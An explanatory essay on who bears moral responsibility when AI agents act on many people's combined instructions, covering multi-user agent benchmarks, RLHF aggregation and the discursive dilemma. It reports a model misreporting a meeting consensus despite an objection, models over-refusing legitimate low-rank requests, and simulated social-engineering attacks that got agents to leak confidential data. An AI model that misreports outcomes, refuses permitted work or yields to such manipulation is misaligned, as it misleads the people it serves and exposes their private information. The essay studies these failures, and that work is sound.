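# Moral responsibility when an AI acts on the combined instructions of many people

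## What does it mean for an AI to act on many people's instructions?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files, to carry out a task someone has given it. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome, roughly, if it is fitting for others to praise or blame them for it. When an agent does harm while following one person's order, that person is the obvious first person to consider blaming. But some agents take instructions from several people at once, and then it may be unclear which of them, if any, is at fault. This problem combines an old question in political philosophy, about who is responsible for what governments and companies do, with a newer one about machines whose behavior nobody fully controls.

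Botto, an "AI artist" dating from 2021, takes its direction from a crowd. According to the Botto project, the software generates tens of thousands of prompts and images each week without human editing and narrows the images to 350. People vote on those, and the project auctions the winner as an NFT, a record of ownership on a blockchain. Fortune (2025) reported that anyone who visits the website can vote, whether or not they have money in the project. The votes also train the software toward its audience's taste. If one week's winner turned out to be a close copy of a living painter's work, many people would have chosen it, but each would only have clicked on a picture they liked.

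A team may share a single assistant. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a customized version of Anthropic's Claude model that began running a newsroom vending machine in November 2025. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with the journalists through a workplace chat program, and it lost hundreds of dollars. The journalists were its customers, but an office that lets all its staff direct one purchasing assistant is in a similar position. Several colleagues write to it, perhaps without reading each other's requests, and it may buy something that no single request called for.

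In a company, different departments can each supply part of an instruction. Suppose the sales department tells an agent to win back lapsed customers, finance sets the discount, and IT gives the agent access to the customer records. The agent writes to everyone on file, including people who had asked the company never to contact them again, even though each department did something ordinary. People in a company can also give conflicting instructions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested language models on conflicts such as a chief executive telling a shared assistant to halt the development of new models while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates to a personal blog.

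The people in a crowd share no procedure beyond the channel through which they send their input. A team is a small group with a common task. An organization has offices, rules and lasting goals, and some philosophers hold that it can be a "group agent" with beliefs and aims of its own. Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Botto's voters are a crowd, but a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) governs Botto, and DAO members typically vote in proportion to the cryptocurrency they hold. In theory, as Weiss (2026) explains in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, a DAO works like an algorithm that logs the votes, calculates a winner and executes the winning proposal in code. Weiss doubts that practice matches the theory, since one person who owns most of the tokens can make the vote a formality.

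### Principals, rules, developers and operators

A *principal* is a person on whose instructions an agent acts. The term comes from the economics of delegation, where a principal gives an agent a task and judges the agent by the result. A person can take part in a conversation with an agent without being a principal. If a manager asks an assistant to find a meeting time, and the assistant asks three colleagues when they are free, the colleagues supply information and the manager remains the only principal. If all four can tell the assistant when to schedule the meeting, it has four principals, whose wishes may conflict.

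Current language models fit this picture badly. Yang and colleagues point out that the models' training data normally attribute every instruction to one user, and that the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for several end users. The researchers had to put everyone's requests into a single user message and label who wanted what, so only text in the prompt distinguished requests from four people from four requests by one person.

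In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic uses the word *principal* for itself, the businesses that build products on its API, and end users. A narrower usage, which suits questions of blame better, keeps the word for the people whose instructions set the agent its task. The *developer* builds the AI system, and the *operator* sets it up and runs it for the principals, which includes deciding who may instruct it and what it can access. One person may hold several of these roles. For example, a member of Botto's DAO is a principal when voting on images, and shares in operating Botto when voting on the project's technology or treasury.

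An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns several people's instructions into one instruction or action. In Botto's weekly contest the rule is a vote. In the company scenario that Yang and colleagues devised, the higher authority prevails when two requests conflict. Majority votes on connected questions can yield a conclusion that most voters reject, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. If nobody has set a rule, the agent still has to handle incompatible requests, and it may in effect apply a rule that nobody chose. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model in that position may favor whoever words a request most assertively.

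### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, so people who give different answers may not be disagreeing. The imagined case in which Botto copies a painting can show how these meanings differ.

The question may be about causes. On the usual test, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, stresses that this settles little, because an act that passes the test is only one causal factor among many. Singling out one person as *the* cause also requires a judgment about what we expect of people in that position. Thompson argues that an oil executive who contributed less to a spill than the rig's crew may still deserve mention as one of its most important causes, if the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty. The developers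 who selected Botto's training images and the painter who made the original are all among the causes of the copy.

*Blameworthiness* requires more than that. To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame for something one did or failed to do. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, on which blame requires that a person caused the harm and that the action was faulty. On this analysis, the painter is clearly not to blame. A voter who recognized the original and voted for the copy anyway remains a candidate for blame, but one who had never seen the original probably does not.

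*Answerability* means owing others an explanation or a response, whether or not one is to blame. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgment and sometimes impose sanctions. A person may owe an explanation because of an office they hold, or because nobody else can explain what happened. Botto's operator could owe the painter an explanation even if every individual in the project had behaved well. Goetze (2022) builds on the similar idea that even if no human is blameworthy for what an autonomous system did, some human can still be responsible for it in another sense, as one agent can be for another's conduct.

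*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it need not depend on blame. Thompson observes that a court can fine an organization whether or not philosophers decide that organizations are moral agents, and that the fine will compensate and deter just as well either way. Conversely, the teaching page *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, from the Alan Turing Institute, treats whether it makes sense to blame a group as a question independent of any fine or sanction. The painter would therefore learn from a court order against Botto's operator who has to pay, but not whether anybody did wrong.

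### When is a person fit to be held responsible?

Blame is the hardest of the four to place when many people instruct one machine, because it depends on what each person was like and what position they were in. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions that he treats as each necessary and together sufficient for an entity to be "fit to be held responsible".

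The first condition is moral agency. The entity must act intentionally, and it must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and let those judgments guide it. A hammer does not qualify because it has no intentions. Many animals pursue goals, but we do not blame them because they cannot assess those goals morally. The second condition is relevant information. The entity must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to assess its choices morally. The third is free choice, meaning the entity has the freedom and control that the choice requires. List leaves open exactly what this freedom involves, because philosophers dispute whether a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise.

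Adults who instruct an AI normally have moral agency, and joining a group does not take it away. Information and control are less secure.

- **Information, through a group:** each member may know their own request and not what the others asked for, as in the sales campaign above.
- **Information, through an AI:** a principal usually cannot see how the system will interpret an instruction or what steps it will take.
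- **Control, through a group:** one vote or one message among many may make no difference to the result.
- **Control, through an AI:** once the instruction has gone in, the system selects the actions, often faster than anyone could intervene.

None of this automatically excuses anyone. Under List's standard of "reasonable access", a person who could easily have checked is not excused. Thompson is stricter about organizations. Deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse, and an executive who did not foresee a particular error can still be responsible if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely. By that standard, the sales department could not excuse itself by saying it had never imagined this agent writing to these customers, because unwanted mail is a predictable result of telling any system to contact everybody. Thompson is also skeptical of officials who say they had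 no choice. Usually they mean that they did not choose the range of options, and they remain responsible for the option they picked.

List's three conditions determine who can be held responsible for a choice. They deliberately leave out whether the choice was a bad one, so a person can satisfy all three without having chosen badly. In List's example, an unforeseeable confluence of pedestrians in a town center causes a stampede, and people get hurt, though neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the local government did anything wrong. List argues that there is then no responsibility to assign, any more than after an earthquake, and that it may be a misnomer to speak of a responsibility gap. Some harms done by jointly instructed AI agents will surely be like this. The difficult cases are those where blame seems warranted but there is no one it can fairly be assigned to.

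### The problem of many hands

Political theorists studied such cases in government long before they arose in AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the collective. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and defended a personal kind that depends on what each individual caused and how voluntarily they acted.

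The phrase covers two problems that are easy to confuse. In the first, somebody is to blame, but what happened is too complicated to trace back to them. Better records would help. The second problem would remain even if investigators knew everything. In the later essay, Thompson grants that even after we have blamed each individual as much as they deserve, the harm a large organization does can exceed the sum of those individual faults.

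In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her argument that when many people contribute to a mishap, its most visible immediate cause is often far from where the decision was made. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels. Companies make software, and no one person within them makes all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, some of them borrowed from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs. It also runs on hardware, and a fault may lie in the machine, in the code or in the way they connect.

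A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, because each person's negligence might not have been fatal without the others'. Many of those involved could still have acted differently, so the case doesn't show that nobody was at fault.

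Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to an outcome. Cooper and colleagues describe a pipeline in which one group frames the problem and collects the data, others train and select a model, and others monitor it in use, often starting from a pre-trained model that another company built. They regard tracing a harm through this pipeline as a technical challenge that engineers can address, which makes it mostly a problem of finding out who contributed to the harm.

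Nearly all the people involved in these accounts make, sell or maintain a system. An AI that takes instructions from many people also involves its principals, who may know nothing about how the system works but told it what to do. Cooper and colleagues mention a danger for users in a note about participatory design, in which end users help to shape a system. When harm follows, others can shift the blame onto those users, even if they are the people harmed.

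### Two problems that share the name "gap"

Many writers on these subjects use the terms "responsibility gap" and "responsibility void" interchangeably. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, point out that the literature discusses two distinct problems. In one, the agent that would normally bear responsibility lacks moral agency, as children, animals and often AI systems do. In the other, the design of a group's decision procedure leaves no single agent who can be held accountable for the outcome, whether the agents are people or machines.

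A *responsibility void* is a group outcome for which no individual member is responsible. A committee using paper ballots could produce one without a computer. An *AI responsibility gap* is a harm done by an AI for which no human seems to meet the conditions of responsibility, because none could foresee or control what the system did. If the argument Andreas Matthias made in 2004 is sound, one person giving one sensible order to one machine would be enough to produce such a gap.

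When an AI acts for many people, it can happen both that no one person controls its instructions and that no one can predict how it will carry them out. Suppose Botto's community votes for a new style by such a wide margin that no single voter could have changed the result, and the software then copies a painting in a way that neither its developers nor its voters could have predicted. Giving one member the final say over the style would not make the copying easier to foresee, and even perfectly predictable software would still be following a vote that no single voter controlled.

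## How are many instructions turned into one action?

Four kinds of rule are in use for combining several people's instructions to one AI agent: the agent follows whoever ranks highest, carries out the result of a vote, acts on preferences it learned from many people's ratings, or applies written principles that members of the public helped to draft. To work out who is to blame, it helps to know who chose the rule, how much it left to the AI's judgment, and whether anyone can still find out what each person asked for.

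### Ranking people by authority

Most companies settle conflicting orders by obeying the more senior person, and a shared AI agent can do the same. Yang and colleagues express the idea as an optimization problem. Each user *i* has a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number to how well an action *a* serves that user, and a weight wᵢ for how much that user counts. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted total,

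w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

from the actions that a set of hard rules permits. One rule forbids the agent to satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior. Another forbids it to reveal private information to anyone the policy does not authorize.

The precedence rule prevents any number of interns from outvoting the chief executive, which the weights alone cannot do. For example, if the chief executive has a weight of 10 and each intern a weight of 1, eleven interns could outvote the chief executive on the weighted total if everyone cared equally about the matter.

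Yang and colleagues leave the formula's weights for an outside party to specify, and they describe the hierarchy in their tests as a parameter of the benchmark, not a recommendation. In real use, they want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. The operator will usually write that policy, and so takes on some responsibility for its consequences.

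The researchers ran 26 language models through three kinds of simulated office task. In one, which tested obedience to rank, two to ten people sent requests, with authority levels from 1 for an intern up to 9 or 10 for top executives, and the model had to list the requests it would accept. A fully correct list scores 100, and the score falls when the model accepts a request that should have given way or refuses one that should have gone through. Gemini-3-Pro scored 97.3, Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 96.9, and the small Llama-3-8B scored 14.8. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 and accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have granted. A low-ranking employee's request can therefore be refused because the assistant is too cautious, even when no higher-ranking request overrides it.

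A model can choose the right instructions and still fail to carry them out. GPT-5.6-Sol satisfied 94.2 percent of the requirements in its instructions when the users' requests were compatible, and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. Models can also make their own assumptions about rank. In one variant, the researchers gave the most authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on job titles.

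In the access-control task, the model guarded confidential information, such as a salary database, and had a list of the people who could see it. Simulated users who were not on the list falsely claimed authorization, invented emergencies or played a role. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but it gave authorized users what they asked for only 60.4 percent of the time.

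Yang and colleagues then reran the access-control episodes with one person speaking at a time. GPT-5.2 served authorized users 39 points better when it spoke with them alone. But it leaked secrets in 32 percent of episodes when it was alone with an attacker, and it had leaked none in the group. How a model treats one principal can depend on who else is in the conversation, and a principal who sees only their own messages has little chance of foreseeing this.

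Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1 percent of cases. When a single organizer spoke for the whole group, with everyone's constraints unchanged, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models tested, so much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of who wanted what. The success rates are less certain, because another language model played the users and using a weaker one lowered them. In one conversation, Llama-3-70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30. A participant called Rupert replied that this was impossible because of system maintenance. The model then announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30, told Rupert that the time worked, and listed him as attending. The transcript preserves the objection, but anyone who read only the final report would think Rupert had agreed.

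A ranking also has no effect when instructions are compatible. The models in these tests were instructed to satisfy every request that did not conflict with another. In the earlier example of the sales campaign, the three departments' instructions did not conflict, so an agent that followed the ranking perfectly would still have written to the people who had asked for no more mail.

The companies that build the models also publish rankings, though these mostly rank types of participant rather than individual people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then operators, then users, but does not treat this as a strict hierarchy. If an operator explains how to prioritize several users, Claude should generally follow this, so one user could have authority over a project's design and another over its budget. If an operator's instructions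 conflict and one is more permissive, Claude should follow the more cautious one.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, has a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally prevails. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but in a chat shared by four colleagues, it would give the decision to whoever wrote last.

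### Enforcing the ranking in code

A company can write down who may see its salary database, and there is no obvious reason to let a language model decide this again in every conversation. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) take this view and move the ranking out of the model into a "harness", the ordinary software that surrounds a model and controls what goes in and out.

The system works in four steps. Before the model runs, a Gatekeeper looks up each user's permissions in the declared policy. A Mediator then calculates each user's weight, identifies the binding requests, and determines whether to grant or refuse what the user wants. A separate run of the model, called a Worker, writes the reply for each user. No Worker sees another user's history, so one person cannot insert instructions into someone else's conversation. Finally, a ComplianceChecker scans each draft and replaces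 it with a refusal if it contains protected information that the recipient is not allowed to see.

Fan and colleagues tried the harness with four models on two of the three tasks from the earlier benchmark. None of the models leaked anything in the access-control tests. A DeepSeek model served authorized users 99 percent of the time, up from about 60 percent without the harness. Accuracy on conflicting instructions also rose sharply, for example from 31 to 78 percent for a GPT model.

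The perfect privacy score is limited evidence of privacy, because the ComplianceChecker searches each draft for the same list of protected strings that the test uses to detect leaks in replies. A reply that revealed a salary in words not on the list would pass both checks. The other gains are harder to attribute to overlap between the harness and the test. The harness did run the benchmark's own instruction checks on drafts and let the model revise them, but when users' requests were compatible, this accounted for only about 8 of the 49 points that the GPT model gained.

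A harness like this stores the path each user's request took, so an investigator can find out whether the policy wrongly authorized someone or the model wrote something the policy forbade. The ranking still disadvantages people at the bottom. In the conflict tests, the average satisfaction of users' instructions stayed below 20 percent because lower-ranking requests often had to yield to higher-ranking ones.

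### Counting votes

A vote weighs instructions by how many people support them, not by what office those people hold. An ambitious recent attempt to direct an AI by vote was Gaitana IA, an avatar that ran for Indigenous seats in Colombia's Congress in the March 8, 2026 election. Members of the Zenú, an Indigenous people of the Caribbean coast, created it and named it after a legendary Indigenous leader.

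Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* describes Carlos Redondo's plan for political AI software he helped create. If a 200-page bill came before Congress, the software would turn it into five infographics and send them to a community of more than 10,000 people. Members would reply with their views. The software would sort the replies into "yes" and "no" and count them, and the majority would determine the vote in Congress.

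Colombian law requires candidates to be human. *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia* (Lozada and Chandran) reported that Redondo therefore stood for the Senate, and a sociologist from the Emberá Katío people for the House of Representatives. Both appeared on the ballot as "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. *Gaitana IA* (Acosta, 2026) put their total at under 3,000 votes, less than 2 percent of the vote for the Indigenous seat. Neither won a seat, so nobody has seen the procedure at work in a legislature.

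The software would have had little influence on the count itself, but a good deal on the steps before it. Five infographics cannot hold everything in 200 pages, and whoever or whatever selects their contents decides what the members are voting on. Sorting the replies also takes judgment. A member might support a fisheries bill only if Congress removes one clause. Recording that reply as either "yes" or "no" would misstate the member's view, and a few hundred such replies could decide a close vote. Redondo conceded that the system still needed to get better at combining diverse opinions.

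Gaitana's creators also differed about what the human representatives would do with the result. Redondo told reporters that the representatives would defer to the platform on all legislative matters, which means they would only have relayed a decision made by others. A co-founder, Natalia Aase, gave them a part in the decision. She told Acosta that once the community reached a consensus, the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". The legal requirement matters in either case because it puts a person in the chamber who can vote differently, and a senator who votes for a cruel law on a platform's instruction has still voted for it.

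Aase also said that a decision needed the approval of at least 100 people. That is only 1 percent of a community of 10,000, so the figure may have been a minimum on top of a simple majority. Aase saw it as protection against corruption, since nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. The same anonymity would make it hard to hold those people accountable. The platform's blockchain could prevent anyone from secretly altering the count, but a count without names does not show who voted for what.

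### Learning from many raters

People can also shape what an AI does without giving it orders, as Botto's voters do when their choices train its software. Chatbot companies use a similar method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, on a large scale. Many people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores each response. They then train the chatbot further to produce responses with higher scores.

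The usual way to fit the scores assumes that the chance of a person preferring response *a* to response *b* depends only on the gap between them:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The chance is one half when the scores are equal and 80 percent when the gap is about 1.39. The formula was meant for a single set of preferences with some random noise, but the comparisons come from many people who want different things, and the reward model's data don't record who made which comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and proves that, when it is present, the standard method ranks responses by a voting rule called *Borda count*. Under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks another candidate lower. For a reward model, a response's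 Borda count corresponds to the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

This can depart from majority rule. Suppose a company is training a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Raters compare three responses: A gives general advice, B gives the same advice plus a line about a grant for low-income students, and C discusses only the grant. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Each cell of the table gives the share of raters who prefer the response in its row to the one in its column.

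| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: advice plus the grant | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: only the grant | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by a clear majority, yet B gets the highest score, and training will push the chatbot toward B. The reason lies in how the fitting works. It adjusts the scores until the number of wins that the formula predicts for each response, over all its comparisons, equals the number it actually got. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins must end up with the highest score. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up.)

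If C, which was nobody's favorite, is removed, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whoever decides which responses the raters compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 who like A best falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average drops to 59.5 percent and A wins, and nothing in the data would show that they had lied. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of Borda count, and that reward learning inherits it.

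Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the paper's example, most of a chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If they are 80 percent of users and the only choice is whether to mention the grant, leaving it out scores 1.39 higher, whether the other 20 percent find the information mildly useful or could not afford college without it. More data would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that favoring whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous, because it would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

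Many contributors to this system would have trouble recognizing their part in it. The engineers chose a standard fitting method, perhaps without knowing that it was a voting rule. The raters clicked on responses they liked, and may not have known that they were helping to decide what poorer students would hear about financial aid. The trained chatbot then applies the result to questions that no rater saw.

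Some of the lost information can be recovered. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a range of scores instead of a single number, which keeps disagreement visible. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, with no labels to distinguish the two kinds. When they trained the reward model on only one kind, differences between responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness. When they trained it on the mixture, the figure fell to 53 percent, a sign that a factor missing from the data was affecting the ratings.

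Using the spread also reduced errors on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. One version of the new method, which scored each response by the low end of its range, did so 13.4 percent of the time. The method shows engineers that people disagreed about a response, but it still doesn't show who those people were.

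### Principles drawn from public input

A developer can ask people to agree on rules instead of inferring what they want from their clicks. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own responses during training. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults helped write a new one on Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

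The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those that had support across the different groups of opinion, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses. Requiring support across groups gave sizable minorities a kind of veto. The constitution left out a statement that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because participants were divided over both. The finished document overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

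In 2025, in a project called collective alignment, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should respond in particular cases and compared their answers with its Model Spec. The answers mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI worked out possible changes and adopted some of them. The public's role was advisory because OpenAI decided which changes to make.

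Written principles are much easier to inspect than a reward model's scores, because anyone can read them and the votes on Polis show how much support a statement had. But a principle that a thousand people endorsed may be too general to settle a given case, or may conflict with another. The model then has to work out what the principles require, and it may reach an answer that few of those people would have expected. It would be odd to blame a participant who voted for honesty if a chatbot later applied that principle by revealing a secret.

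### Executing a result or interpreting wishes

In some of these arrangements, the AI is mainly an *executor* that carries out a result a fixed procedure has already computed, as a DAO's code is meant to do. In others, it is an *interpreter* that works out what people's wishes mean when taken together. An office assistant does this when several colleagues write to it and nobody has told it whose requests come first.

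One way to tell an executor from an interpreter is to consider whether another model would produce the same outcome. If the model is an executor, its replacement should. In the test of obedience to a ranking, every model got the same requests and the same hierarchy, yet their scores ranged from 14.8 to 97.3, so the differences came from the models. The researchers also ran the models at a setting that adds randomness, which means even the same model can answer the same messages differently.

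This affects what an investigation can establish. If an executor causes harm, investigators can repeat the calculation and look for the fault in the instructions, the rule or the code. With an interpreter, they also have to explain why it read the instructions as it did, and the principals may all truthfully say that they meant something else. In Rupert's meeting, the people gave clear answers, but the model reported an agreement that those answers did not contain.

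Most of the systems described here combine interpretation with mechanical calculation. Gaitana was to interpret thousands of replies and then count them mechanically. Harness-MU computes who prevails, then leaves the model to work out how to do what that person wants. Identifying which steps involve interpretation is therefore more useful than labeling the whole system, because those are the steps where the AI makes its own contribution.

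Operators may still have reason to prefer an interpreter in some cases. In the sales campaign, an interpreter with access to the customers' records might have noticed the requests for no further contact and asked someone before sending the messages. An executor would have sent them. It would also carry out the result of a vote that ended in a discursive dilemma, even though most of the voters reject that result.

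## Can a group instruct an AI to do what none of its members wants?

A group can do this if its members vote on reasons and leave the AI to draw the conclusion. Suppose three partners, A, B and C, own some flats and direct an AI agent that manages them. One tenant has fallen behind on the rent. The partners agree that eviction is justified only if the arrears are serious, the tenant received valid notice, and no hardship exemption protects the tenant. They have told the agent to file for eviction if a majority says yes on all three points, and they send in these answers:

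| Whose answers | Serious arrears? | Valid notice? | Free of any exemption? | Evict, on these answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partner B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Partner C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Every question passes, so the agent files for eviction, even though each partner's own answers oppose it. A may dislike the tenant and be glad to see them go, but A also thinks the arrears are too small to justify eviction. If C was right that the tenant was exempt, the eviction is wrongful as well as unwanted. That still leaves open whether anyone is responsible for it.

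None of the partners reasoned badly. The problem arose because no partner was in all three majorities. B and C carried the vote on the arrears, A and C the vote on the notice, and A and B the vote on the exemption.

### From courts to other groups

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) describes a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. If the court votes on each ground separately, both fail 2–1 and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result was unfair to the defendant, but they also saw an advantage in it, because a court that agrees on its reasons is more likely to treat similar cases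 alike.

This became known as the *doctrinal paradox*, in which voting on the legal issues and voting on the outcome can lead to opposite rulings. The mathematical pattern is older. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) traces versions of it to work by Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem can affect any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons, and called it the *discursive dilemma*. In one of his examples, the workers who own a company are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. With three workers, the answers can match the pattern in the eviction table, so that a majority accepts every condition but every worker opposes the sacrifice. The group must either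 follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

### Why a better voting rule does not solve it

It is natural to suspect majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet a short list of conditions, most of which sound hard to refuse. Three of them concern how the rule treats people and questions:

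- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of answers that people might give, as long as each person's own answers fit together.
- *Anonymity*: only the answers matter, and not who gave them. If A and B swapped ballots, the result would be the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to a question depends only on its members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. If two votes are enough to settle that the arrears are serious, two votes are enough to settle whether to evict.

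The other conditions concern the group's resulting views. These are *complete* if the group takes a side on every question, and *consistent* if it never accepts both a statement and its denial. They are *deductively closed* if the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts. According to the theorem, no rule meets all the conditions when the questions include two independent ones and a third about whether the answer to both is yes.

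The three partners can illustrate the proof. Suppose they all agree that the tenant has no exemption, so only the arrears and the notice are in question. A and B answer those two questions as before and still oppose eviction. C answers yes to both and now favors it. Three statements then have two supporters each: "the arrears are serious", "the notice was valid" and "we should not evict". Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat statements with equal support alike, so it accepts all three or none of them, and it contradicts itself either way. If it accepts all three, it accepts both reasons for evicting but refuses to evict. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to hold that the arrears are minor, that the notice was invalid, and that it should evict anyway.

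The argument also applies to larger groups. It extends to five people if we add one who supports all three statements and one who opposes all three, which gives each statement one more supporter. In a group with an even number of members, a tie over eviction is enough to cause the contradiction. The proof does not depend on a simple majority, so requiring two-thirds would not help.

Grandi shows which sets of questions are safe to decide by majority vote. Majority voting can never produce a contradiction if every rule connecting the questions can be broken down into rules that each link at most two of them. One such rule is "if we evict, the notice must be valid". The group would break it only if one majority favored eviction and another denied that the notice was valid. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that person would have contradicted themselves. Three majorities need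 not have a member in common, which is why the partners' rule is unsafe. An operator could check whether the rules meet this condition before letting anyone vote.

Numerical instructions can clash in the same way. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which implies a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averages have the same problem. Dietrich and List prove a similar impossibility theorem for a wide class of such problems, under slightly different conditions. If the partners' agent took the median of their figures for rent, occupancy and income, it might be unable to meet all three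 targets at once.

### What each way out gives up

Groups do make decisions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. The table shows how several procedures would handle the partners' original answers.

| Procedure | Condition given up | Does the agent file? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the three questions and deduce the decision | Systematicity | Yes |
| Vote only on whether to evict | Systematicity and completeness | No |
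| Take the questions in order, with earlier answers binding later ones | Systematicity | Depends on the order |
| Give one partner the final say | Anonymity | No, whichever partner it is |
| Accept only what all three partners support | Completeness | No |

The partners' own rule is the *premise-based procedure*, in which a group votes on each reason and lets the results settle the conclusion. Under this rule, the group coherently holds that the arrears are serious, the notice was valid, no exemption applies, and the tenant should therefore go. No partner holds that position, and cases like this are one reason some philosophers think a group can have views of its own. The procedure's main advantage is that the group can state its reasons, so a tenant who receives them can challenge any that are false.

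With the *conclusion-based procedure*, the partners vote only on whether to evict. The tenant stays, but the group has no shared explanation of why. The reason can matter later, because the partners could replace a defective notice, while an exemption might protect the tenant for much longer.

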